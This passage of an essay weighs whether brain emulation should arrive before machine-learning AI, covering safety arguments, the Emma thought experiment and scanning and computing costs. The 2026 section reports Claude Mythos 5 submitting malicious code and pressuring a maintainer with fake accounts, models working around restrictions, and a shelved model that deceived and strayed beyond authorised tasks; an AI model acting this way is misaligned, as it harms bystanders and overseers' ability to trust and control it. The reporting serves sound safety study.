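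Under Nelson's method, a funder closes projects that perform badly. A funder concerned with safety would also need to stop some that perform well, such as a brain-scanning project whose discoveries would speed up neuromorphic AI. The funder would have to decide beforehand which results should lead it to stop a project, who would judge them, and whether the researchers could publish them. The judge should be independent of the laboratory, because its staff would have jobs and reputations at stake.

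A halt should be easy to reverse when a project is merely disappointing. In July 1944, measurements suggested that the simpler of two bomb designs would not work with plutonium. Oppenheimer began closing down work on that design. But because the measurements were new and he thought the interpretation might be wrong, he told Groves that for the next month they should be able to restart the work without losing more than a month's progress.

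If a project has become dangerous, the funder needs a lasting halt, which is much harder to arrange. Researchers can take their knowledge elsewhere, and another funder may want the results. Groves could add thermal diffusion in 1944 because the Navy had kept working on it, though his own project had passed it over. A funder who tried to end a dangerous line of research might likewise find that someone else had continued it.

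## The case for brain emulation arriving first

For a cautious funder who wants to develop the safest route first, brain emulation is the slower route with the most detailed case behind it. Salamon did not expect a world with emulations to be stable. Emulated researchers could design advanced AI faster than biological ones, so such a world would end either in advanced AI or in a lasting halt to research. But a world without emulations is no more stable. From either starting point, humanity could die out, fall under permanent totalitarian rule, or go through an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly improve themselves, with or without human control. Salamon preferred to start with emulation, judging that it gave humanity better odds.

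### A relatively known quantity

Much of the argument is that emulations would be more familiar than other kinds of AI. An accurate copy of a person would have that person's goals, whereas an AI designed from scratch could have almost any. Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" and concludes that, because people know roughly how people behave, they can do more of the safety work before the technology exists. A parliament could decide in advance, for instance, who may copy an emulation or how many votes a thousand copies should have, but writing rules for a machine whose design nobody knows yet is much harder.

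The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours adds in its profile *Whole brain emulation* that emulation should give some warning, because researchers will very probably emulate a roundworm before a person. Even so, the organisation is unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good overall.

The last stage could still be abrupt. Emulation needs brain scans, models of how cells behave, and computing power. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson argues that the transition would be least disruptive if computing power matured last, and most disruptive if cell models did. If computing power is the last to mature, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and will spread as hardware gets cheaper. But if the cell models come last, enough computers may already exist to quickly copy one working emulation into a large workforce. Hanson therefore favoured hurrying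 cell modelling most. Data centres built since then for machine learning have made an abrupt transition more plausible, unless each emulation needs so much hardware that computing power stays scarce.

Bostrom doubted that familiarity would help as much as its supporters hoped. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he pointed out that people would know much less about a modified emulation than about an ordinary mind, and that engineers could design an AI to be understandable. He also thought an emulation might need to be more accurate to inherit human values than to do useful work. A company could then have an emulation it can sell long before it has one it can trust, and commercial pressure would encourage it to stop improving the emulation's accuracy at that point.

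Even a perfect copy of a human brain would inherit human faults. 80,000 Hours notes that people can be selfish and cruel, and that a person's motives might change in such a strange environment. Salamon made a similar concession by showing the audience a picture of marching soldiers.

### Eth's J-curve

Eth (2017) explains in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* why a design fairly close to the human brain might be more dangerous than one that is either very close or not close at all. He compares AI built from scratch, including machine learning, with neuromorphic AI and brain emulation.

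| Design | How hard is it to give it chosen values? | Does it come with human values? | Eth's view of its safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI built from scratch | Hard | No | Intermediate |
| Neuromorphic AI | Harder, because the design is messier | Not reliably | Lowest |
| Brain emulation | Perhaps hardest of all | Yes, as far as the original person has them | Highest |

Two effects produce this ranking. The more a design resembles the brain, the messier it gets and the harder it is to align with values someone else has chosen. But a design that very closely resembles a particular person's brain already contains that person's values, including compassion, so nobody has to write them down. Eth combines these effects in a plot of expected safety against similarity to the brain, and the curve dips and then rises steeply, like a J.

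Eth drew the curve from his own judgement, without measurements, and its most important feature is the position of the steep part. If a copy needs to be nearly perfect before it has dependable human values, most attempts at emulation will land in the dip. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation. He thinks speeding up emulation is worthwhile only if it makes emulation more likely to come first without also making neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. Brain research could easily fail to meet that condition.

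Eth gives several reasons to think mistakes with emulation would be survivable. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so a slightly faulty emulation might still be safe. Psychologists and psychiatrists already have ways to detect antisocial tendencies. An unsafe emulation would also be only one more human-level mind, and none of the seven billion people alive when Eth wrote had taken over the world.

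Brains tolerate some disturbances better than others. According to a 2026 memo on whether to fund emulation research, people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, while drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably change memory, mood and personality. An emulation whose neurons fire correctly but learn by slightly wrong rules could therefore pass an interview in its first hour and become a different person over the following months, so screening would have to continue for as long as the emulation ran.

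The comparison with seven billion people is weaker still, because none of those people can copy themselves. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* notes that a single uploaded brain could become a vast population of very fast thinkers. Salamon warned that a clan of copies might take over through economic means or hacking. Eth's reassurance works for one emulation at ordinary speed but becomes less convincing as copies multiply.

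He also expects emulations to improve themselves slowly, because evolution left the brain's design tangled and hard to upgrade, so humanity could probably "pull the brakes" on a dangerous one. Bostrom was unsure whether the take-off would be slower. A slower take-off would give people more time to respond, but it would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge together, which he considered bad.

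### Who would be uploaded

If an emulation's safety comes from the person it copies, it matters a great deal who is copied. Eth expects public debate about whom to upload first, and expects more people to favour someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical. Early emulations would then be more ethical on average than the general population, although unscrupulous rich or powerful people might also get themselves uploaded.

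Other pressures would shape even the first group. Early scanning will probably destroy the brain, so a living volunteer would have to accept death for an unproven technology. Anyone willing to do that may have an unusual appetite for risk, a worrying trait in someone who might later help decide when an advanced AI is safe to run. Laboratories could instead scan people who have already died, but only those who had arranged to have their brains preserved.

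Later on, employers might do most of the choosing. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) uses standard economics to describe a lightly regulated world in which emulations are common. A company trains one worker and copies them as often as it likes. The supply of labour grows enormously, the economy might double every month or even every week, and wages fall to the cost of running a copy. Biological humans can no longer earn a living by working, though those who own property or shares become rich. Hanson compares them to today's retired people, whom the rest of society could rob but doesn't.

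Some of the working arrangements are strange. Hanson imagines a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor has the rest of the day off and remembers a life of leisure, although the copies together have done 2,000 hours of work. In a company of 341 people where every manager has four subordinates, one person running 21 times faster than the others could replace the top 21 managers.

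Companies in an economy of brain emulations would scan the smartest, most conscientious and most adaptable workers, and could test their loyalty. Hanson suggests that copies of a few hundred people might make up most of a population of trillions. Eth accepts that this market selection could outweigh any early preference for scanning ethical people.

It would also create a severe common-cause failure. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of highly capable people would abuse great power, and that selection takes no account of this. A group of 300 originals would include three such people on average. If the originals were copied equally into a population of three trillion, those three would account for 30 billion minds. The early online essay on hedging expressed the hope that a thousand different experts would check one another. They can, but a thousand copies of one expert will tend to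 make the same mistake or give in to the same temptation.

Competition might also change how copies treat one another. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that evolutionary pressure would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Shulman treats the unity of such groups as both a danger and an opportunity, because they could override human values more easily than ordinary organisations can, but might also solve global coordination problems that no one else has solved.

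### Turning a lead into centuries

Salamon argues that developers in an arms race have a reason to neglect safety if they fear losing, and that a large lead reduces this fear. Salamon puts the United States' lead over the next country in building a nuclear bomb at four years. If a project with a similar lead reached emulation first and ran emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years for safety work before the nearest rival caught up.

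The gain depends on both the lead and the speed. Only the four-year lead at 100 or 1,000 times human speed comes from Salamon, and the shorter leads are invented for comparison. The lowest speed is about the most that current hardware might allow, according to the 2026 memo.

| Lead over the nearest rival | Subjective time at 5 times human speed | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
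| Four years | 20 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |
| One year | 5 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| One month | 5 months | 8 years | 83 years |

A rival that steals the software could cut the lead from years to weeks. The leader also has to spend that time on safety, even though it could use the same fast researchers to build a more powerful AI or win a war.

To an emulated researcher running at a thousand times human speed, a month-long computer run would seem to take 83 years. Salamon counts this as an advantage, because emulations could watch an experimental AI closely as it developed. But it is a handicap for safety research that needs many large experiments, as much of today's alignment research does. Thousands of subjective years would help most with problems that people can solve by thinking.

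Nobody knows whether a mind could keep working for that long, either. Hanson's later writing suggests that an emulation's performance would decline badly after a century or so of subjective experience. A 4,000-year project might therefore need to restart its researchers from earlier copies some forty times. Each restart would erase the understanding they had built up since the copy was made, leaving only their written notes.

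### Values that drift

Emulations could change themselves much more easily than biological people can, and would have strong reasons to do so, since a slightly better memory or longer attention span would be valuable in every copy. Salamon compares the brain to badly organised computer code, which is hard to improve deliberately, but notes that emulations could try random variations and copy whatever worked. Salamon also warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

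Eth answers that emulations would be careful about changing themselves because they would not want to become the kind of people they now disapprove of. But people use their values to decide what to change next, so a small unnoticed shift in those values can make a larger one seem acceptable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each modification has a 1 percent chance of seriously damaging someone's values. After 100 modifications, the chance that the values are intact is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If unmodified copies of the same person examined every change and caught nine out of ten harmful ones, the chance would rise to about 90 percent. Saved copies therefore offer a protection that biological people taking a new drug do not have. The amount of protection depends on whether the unmodified copies can still understand what the improved version is thinking.

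The 2026 memo is more pessimistic. It argues that making someone much smarter is a far larger change than the chemical ones that already alter personality, and that engineers would probably find the effects harder to interpret in a copied brain than in a system they had designed. This objection applies mainly to plans to turn an emulation into a superintelligence. A team that kept its emulations unmodified would avoid most of the risk, but its advantage would have to come from running them fast and in large numbers.

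### Eth's reply on the second transition

Bostrom's main strategic objection to emulation arriving first was that a second transition, to machines designed from scratch, would follow. The structure of the brain limits what an emulation can become, while a machine designed from scratch has no such limit and should eventually be more powerful. Eth reads Bostrom as ultimately leaning towards machines first for this reason.

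Eth agrees that the later transition would be much more dangerous than the arrival of emulation. For him, that makes the effect of emulations on the later transition the main consideration, and he argues that they would improve it in several ways:

- **Better researchers:** if society uploads people who are especially intelligent and ethical, they are the people it would most want to design advanced AI. They could think much faster than biological researchers and carefully improve themselves.
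- **A wider range of values:** a well-coordinated group from many cultures could work out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.
- **More careful workers:** from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, Eth takes the prediction that typical emulations would be more rational and patient than people today, and would make fewer mistakes. There is weaker evidence that they would also be more law-abiding, better coordinated and more concerned with preparing for disasters.
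- **More teaching:** an AI might learn human values by observing people and receiving their feedback. Emulations running a thousand times faster could supply much more of both.
- **Closer connection:** some researchers have proposed linking an AI to a human nervous system, so that the person supplies the wishes and the AI carries them out. Engineers could connect an AI to a virtual brain more easily than to a biological one, and a fast emulation would be less likely to hold the AI back.
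- **Patience:** neuromorphic AI might become easier to build once emulations exist, but emulations might recognise the danger and avoid it. Because they think so fast, waiting for a safer design would cost them less calendar time.

Eth says that such a team could "possibly" build a safe machine, but that if the team failed, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed.

Bostrom accepted part of this argument. *Superintelligence 27* reports his view that an AI is probably easier to control when its controllers are closer to it in ability, and that emulation could extend the leading project's advantage and let that project develop AI with little interference. Hanson argued in 2011 that if nobody can prove beforehand that an AI is safe, people will have to control it as it runs, and they will do better if they are numerous and fast compared with the AI. He gave this less weight than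 other considerations because he thought a sudden takeover by a single machine was unlikely.

The comparison between the two teams is convincing but incomplete. A team that thinks faster and makes fewer mistakes should do better at the same task. But the outcome also depends on the least careful team, and careless developers could use cheap copies of good engineers too. If emulation speeds up safety research and dangerous development equally, both will happen sooner, but safety research will be no more likely to finish first. Eth recognises part of the problem when he says that Hanson's fiercely competitive economy might lead companies to treat safeguards as luxuries they can't afford.

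Another weakness of the teaching proposal is that most of the feedback would come from emulations of a few hundred people chosen for their productivity, so an AI might learn the values of very diligent employees and treat them as humanity's.

Eth's reply is strongest where one cautious project has a long lead and chooses whom to upload. In an open market, it is hard to say whether emulations would make the transition to advanced AI safer, so Bostrom's preference for a single dangerous transition becomes more attractive.

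### The competition in 2026

Salamon and Eth were comparing two hypothetical technologies, but machine learning now has a track record. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes one case. During a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

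The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though its answers to separate questions often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also mentioned more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much their conduct had improved.

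Other models have gone beyond their instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude acting in unintended ways on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

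This record partly supports the case for emulation. Mythos 5 did things that it could recognise as harmful. Inherited human motives should make that kind of failure less common, because most people would stop if they learned that they were about to sabotage a stranger's work.

The 2026 memo nevertheless doubts that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than a heavily tested AI. Developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and they will have put far more effort into designing and testing the model. Even a perfect copy of a reliable person would face circumstances no human has experienced, such as waking up as one of a thousand copies. OpenAI's decision supports the memo in one respect, because tests found the problem before release.

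No brain emulation exists, so the lack of recorded misbehavior is not evidence that emulations would be safe. The closest evidence comes from people in positions of trust, some of whom steal from the sites they guard. On present evidence, a faithful copy of a carefully chosen person would probably have safer motives than a current machine-learning system of similar ability. However, developers would have less experience checking whether the copy was faithful.

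### Emma the Emulation

An emulation might be able to suffer, which makes testing it a moral problem as well as a technical one. Bradley and Saad (2025) explore this in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* through a story about an emulation called Emma. After AI causes a series of disasters in the 2030s, governments ban more advanced machine-learning systems. By 2080 a company called OpenMind has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, and it uses brain scans from thousands of volunteers to build Emma.

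Emma begins as an average of many brains and spends the equivalent of several million years confused. After about another million years of adjustments, she can think coherently. OpenMind then spends about ten million subjective years testing whether her values conflict with humanity's interests, altering her brain when it dislikes the results, and testing her again. Copies of Emma go through another ten billion subjective years before the company releases her, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

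Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this process. Six of them come from measures with an obvious safety purpose.

| What OpenMind does | Why it seems prudent | The wrong to Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Stages false escapes into the real world | Shows how she would act if free | Deception |
| Alters her beliefs and goals | Removes dangerous aims | Brainwashing |
| Secretly monitors her thoughts | Could expose hidden plans | Surveillance |
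| Keeps her in sealed virtual environments | Prevents a real escape | Confinement |
| Limits her ability to seek power or improve herself | Reduces the harm she could do | Stunting |
| Deletes unsuccessful versions | Stops unsafe copies from surviving | Destruction |

The other four wrongs are creating her for the company's purposes, making her suffer, exploiting her labour and denying her any political voice. Bradley and Saad add that a mind so unlike a normal human's might be vulnerable to harms nobody can imagine.

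OpenMind could try to compensate Emma with a lot of pleasure. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, since most shoppers prefer cheap meat to meat from well-treated animals. Compensation also doesn't erase a wrong. Having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching them. And rewarding one copy does nothing for the copies already deleted.

The company might argue instead that a less ethical rival would otherwise get there first. But if every company reasons this way, they create the race they use as an excuse. OpenMind also couldn't easily rely on Emma's consent, because it can't obtain it before shaping the mind that would give it, and the tests work only if she doesn't know what is happening.

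These objections don't require certainty that Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the probability that she is conscious and has moral interests at 50 percent or more. They think it unreasonable to put the probability that her interests are comparable to an ordinary human's below 1 percent. Even at 1 percent, ten billion subjective years of testing would carry the same expected weight as 100 million years of testing on beings who certainly had such interests.

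Some of Emma's treatment follows from how OpenMind made her. A single volunteer could agree to the tests before the scan, and an accurate copy would not need millions of years to become coherent. But the first attempts to copy a person would probably include many failures, and the original's consent probably could not bind a copy who wakes up and wants to leave.

Hanson is more optimistic about emulated lives in general. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* he was confident that they would be numerous and worth living, and he treated this as a reason to hurry. Bradley and Saad could accept that most such lives would be good overall and still object to how a company had made the emulations safe.

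The argument also covers advanced machine-learning systems that might have moral interests, so choosing machine learning does not avoid the problem. The problem is more pressing for emulations because their resemblance to a human brain, which is supposed to make them safe, also makes them more likely to be conscious.

Salamon's plan faces this difficulty because it involves testing a person repeatedly, restarting them from a saved copy and placing them in a tightly controlled role. Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might prevent it. A project that treated its emulations as it would treat human employees could still choose decent people to emulate and run the emulations quickly, but it would have to give up many of the secret tests and resets that might reveal whether they had remained decent.

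## The time and cost of emulating a human brain

Salamon's plan needs a working emulation of a human brain before advanced machine intelligence arrives. As of December 2026, nobody has fully emulated even a roundworm, which has about 300 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

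They reserve the word "emulation" for a system that does what a brain does for the same internal reasons, whereas a simulation only has to match what the brain does. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the real memory or report that it had none.

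To emulate a person, researchers would have to preserve the brain, scan it, trace its wiring, work out how its neurons respond and change, run the model and check it. They can already do the first three steps with small amounts of tissue, but they know much less about how neurons change.

### Preserving and scanning

Technicians treat the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has scanned in enough detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. The process destroys the tissue, so researchers can't go back for other details they later discover they needed.

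Electron microscopes are also slow, and they show the shape of a connection but little of its chemistry. The 2026 memo on whether to fund emulation research estimates that imaging a mouse brain would take 80 microscope-years, or one year with 80 microscopes. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion.

Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells until ordinary light microscopes can pick out synapses, the junctions between neurons. They can also stain particular proteins. The memo estimates the time for a human brain as follows:

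- The sharpest version of the method scans about 1.3 cubic millimetres per microscope per year. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years.
- Another type of microscope collects images 56 times as fast, but not yet sharply enough to trace every neuron.
- Combining that speed with the sharper method would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years.

A laboratory with 16,000 of these microscopes could then scan a brain in a year, for about $4 billion. This estimate assumes that one round of staining is enough and that two techniques researchers have so far shown only separately can be combined. Each round reveals four to six proteins, so mapping 20 proteins would take about four rounds and 64,000 microscope-years. Schons warns in *Building Brains on a Computer* that an accurate model might need hundreds of different molecular labels.

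### Tracing the wiring

Software follows each neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring map called a connectome. The first, of a roundworm in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recent work on zebrafish larvae has lowered the cost to about $100 per neuron.

Mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron. Schons calculates that a human map would cost about $1 billion if the price fell to one cent per neuron. That would require a further 10,000-fold drop, while the price has fallen 165-fold over the past four decades. Mammalian brains are also harder to map because their neurons are larger and have more branches. For rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron.

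Some recent gains have been much faster than the long-run trend. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that proofreading the map would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million to a few hundred million dollars might be enough. One reason is PATHFINDER, a Google program that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Another is a technique from the non-profit E11 Bio that gives each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, so software can distinguish neighbouring neurons.

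The largest finished map, published in September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026), *A connectomics milestone*. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. At the same rate per neuron, mapping a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour, so it won't be feasible until software does nearly all the proofreading.

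### How neurons respond and change

Researchers have had the roundworm's wiring for nearly 40 years and still can't reproduce most of its behaviour, partly because a wiring map doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated the worm's neurons and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than the wiring suggested, because some chemical messages bypass the synapses. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports similar mismatches in fruit flies.

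Recording every neuron in a living brain would help, but nobody has done this for any animal, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same research project. The best worm recordings capture about half the neurons, and only for minutes. In mice, researchers can record about one million of 70 million neurons at once, and light scatters too much in deeper tissue to see the rest. For large brains, researchers will probably have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape and molecules, an approach Schons calls speculative.

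Most existing models also leave out learning. A brain learns largely by strengthening some connections, weakening others and growing new ones. Write x for the current activity of all the neurons, u for what the senses detect and W for the strengths of the connections. A model with fixed connections repeatedly calculates

next x = f(x, u, W)

and never changes W. Suppose a dog hears a bell before every meal. In a real dog, the connections between the sound and the food grow stronger until the bell alone makes it salivate. In the model, the earlier bells leave a trace only in x, and that activity soon fades, so the hundredth bell has the same effect as the first. The memo expects a human model of this kind to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, without forming any new memories. A language model also runs with fixed connections, but it can refer back to the text of a conversation, and a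 brain keeps no such transcript.

A model that learns needs a second equation:

next W = g(W, x, chemical state)

Nobody knows well enough how synapses change over time to emulate a brain. Some changes take less than a second, while others take weeks and depend on genes, hormones and sleep. The microscopes that show synapses clearly also destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to watch one synapse change from day to day.

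The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and examining different ones at different times. Nobody knows how many of these measurements would be enough, but a million might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, which is more than the scan itself.

### A fly in a virtual body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a video of a simulated fruit fly following taste cues towards food, stopping to clean itself when virtual dust gathered on it, and then eating. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team joined a published model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, to a published model of its body.

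The two models exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When the fly touches sugar, for example, the brain model's taste neurons activate. The software calculates how the activity spreads, reads the activity of a few neurons that send commands to the body, and turns it into instructions such as "turn" or "walk faster". The movement then changes what the fly senses.

The brain model had done well in earlier tests, with 91 percent accuracy on 164 predictions about real flies. But the simulated fly lacks a lot:

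- **Control of the body:** a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands down from the brain, and the simulation uses a handful. Separate controllers, which engineers trained to imitate real flies, move the legs.
- **Vision:** the visual system runs but barely affects behaviour, and Eon describes it as somewhat "decorative".
- **Escape:** the brain model responds to approaching threats, but the team has not yet connected this response to the body.
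- **Learning and internal states:** hunger, hormones and changing connections are largely missing.

Engineers also set by hand how much a given neuron affects movements such as the speed of a turn, so Eon warns against treating the fly as proof that wiring alone can reproduce an animal's whole behaviour. The demonstration is a useful test bed, but it is still some way from an emulation by the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues.

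Newer maps could replace some of the guesswork. The brain model was built from a map that stopped at the neck. The male map of September 2026 also includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in Nature in June, maps both the brain and nerve cord of a female. Eon lists adding the nerve cord as a next step. But a map from a single dead fly can't show how its connections would have changed with experience.

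### Running a human emulation

The memo also estimates what a human emulation would cost to run if all the earlier steps succeeded. It assumes a model with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, simulated in time steps of a tenth of a millisecond. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so updating every synapse at every time step would be very wasteful. The memo therefore assumes software that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it.

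Memory then becomes the main limit. The state of all the synapses takes up about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes. The memo's reference chip, Nvidia's H100, is a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind AI companies use, and holds 80 gigabytes:

3,500,000 ÷ 80 ≈ 44,000 GPUs

The memo rounds this to 40,000 GPUs. If engineers can leave out the weakest synapses without harm, the number falls to 20,000, or perhaps 10,000. At $2 per GPU per hour, the middle estimate of 20,000 GPUs would cost $40,000 an hour.

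Speeding up the emulation is difficult because all the GPUs have to finish one step before any can start the next. With 20,000 GPUs, the calculations for each step take about 11 microseconds (millionths of a second).

| Speed compared with a human | Time available per step | Can 20,000 GPUs keep up? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 100 microseconds | Yes |
| 5 times | 20 microseconds | Yes, with about 9 microseconds left for communication |
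| 10 times | 10 microseconds | No, the calculations alone take longer |
| 100 times | 1 microsecond | No, one message between GPUs takes about this long |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 microseconds | No |

Even five times human speed is optimistic by current standards. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs, and their model ran at 1/120 of real time. They guessed the wiring from a coarse brain scan and gave each neuron far fewer synapses than a real one has.

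These figures are a serious problem for the hundredfold and thousandfold speeds that Salamon and Shulman considered. One emulation would also cost about $350 million a year to run. A team of 100 would cost $35 billion a year and use two million GPUs, about 5 percent of the memo's forecast for worldwide AI computing power at the end of 2026. An hour of an emulation's work would cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human expert, so Hanson's economy of cheap copied workers could not exist at these prices.

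How fast an emulation can run depends mostly on how much biological detail it needs. The memo cites an estimate of the computing power behind the brain's useful work that is several hundred times lower than the memo's own figure. Much higher speeds might be possible if emulations can be simplified that much, or if engineers build chips specially for them.

Engineers could also train a smaller network to copy the emulation's behaviour. The memo's author thinks such a network could reproduce a person's responses over the next few seconds, but is much less confident that it could reproduce how their beliefs develop over years. Salamon and Shulman's plan needs both high speed and long-term fidelity, and there is no evidence yet that a simplified model could provide both.

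### Checking the copy

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the field has no agreed standard for judging an emulation. They recommend testing whether a model predicts neural activity that wasn't used to build it, responds correctly when researchers disturb it, and behaves properly in a body. Matching neural activity alone isn't enough, because different combinations of settings can produce similar patterns.

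Scanning a human brain would kill the person whose behaviour the copy has to match, so researchers could compare the copy only with earlier recordings and the memories of people who knew the original. Slow running speeds would also delay the tests. At five times human speed, testing whether someone's character stays stable for ten subjective years would take two years and cost about $700 million.

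Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. The main safety argument for emulation, however, depends on faithfully copying a carefully chosen person, which would take further work that Schons's estimates leave out.

### Budgets and dates

Schons gives optimistic estimates for each stage and makes each depend on success at the one before.

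| Brain | Neurons | Cost | Date | How far off the estimate could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect or young fish | Under 1 million | About $100 million | In three to eight years | Depends on funding and a few technical advances |
| Mouse | 70 million | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost and ten more years |
| Human | 86 billion | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost and 20 to 50 more years |

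Current funding is tiny by comparison. The memo gives a rough guess of a few tens of millions of dollars a year for emulation itself. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year, though the total depends heavily on what counts as basic.

Less ambitious projects are slow too. A Stanford initiative to build a "digital twin" of the human brain plans to collect data for five years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about the project's usefulness and feasibility.

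### Machine learning's lead

Machine learning already does some of the work that supporters of emulation hoped fast digital researchers would do. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

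Leading models scored under 1 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it would fall 169-fold in two years, about as much as the price of wiring maps fell in four decades. The two prices measure very different things, but the comparison gives some idea of how far behind emulation is.

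The gap in spending is just as wide. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) gives figures that imply Nvidia's data-centre sales were about $108 billion in one quarter. That is more than Schons's central estimate for the entire human emulation project. Some of those chips could one day run emulations, but buying them does not speed up microscopes or explain how synapses change.

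Forecasters mostly expect machine learning to produce advanced intelligence before brain emulation does. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Legg's forecast is sooner than the memo's estimate of five to ten years.

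The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* also favoured machine learning, though they were forecasting the first conscious system, not the first very capable one. If Schons's central date is right, machine learning would have to take more than another 20 years to reach AGI for a human emulation to come first.

### Could AI speed up emulation?

AI might make emulation possible long before that date. Software such as PATHFINDER has already removed much of the proofreading, which three years ago was the largest cost of mapping a mouse brain. More capable AI could design experiments, run laboratories and find simpler models of neurons.

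Schons expects large gains in some steps but doubts that they will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. Chemicals take time to soak into tissue, and neurons take time to grow. In an invented example, a 20-year programme consists of 12 years of computer work and 8 years of laboratory work, done in sequence. If AI makes the computer work 100 times faster, the programme still takes just over 8 years.

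The memo assumes teams could do more laboratory work in parallel. Given AGI and about $10 billion of equipment, it estimates that a human emulation would take about six months if nearly everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. Neurons in dishes need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. Researchers would then have to test the whole process on mice before risking a human brain, and a cautious team might try monkeys as well. The human scan alone needs several weeks of chemical preparation, however many microscopes are available.

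So if AGI arrived in 2030, emulation might follow in 2031 or 2032, well before Schons's date but still too late to be first. For AI to help emulation arrive first, it would have to be good enough to transform laboratory biology before it was powerful enough to be dangerous, or people would have to stop developing it at that point.

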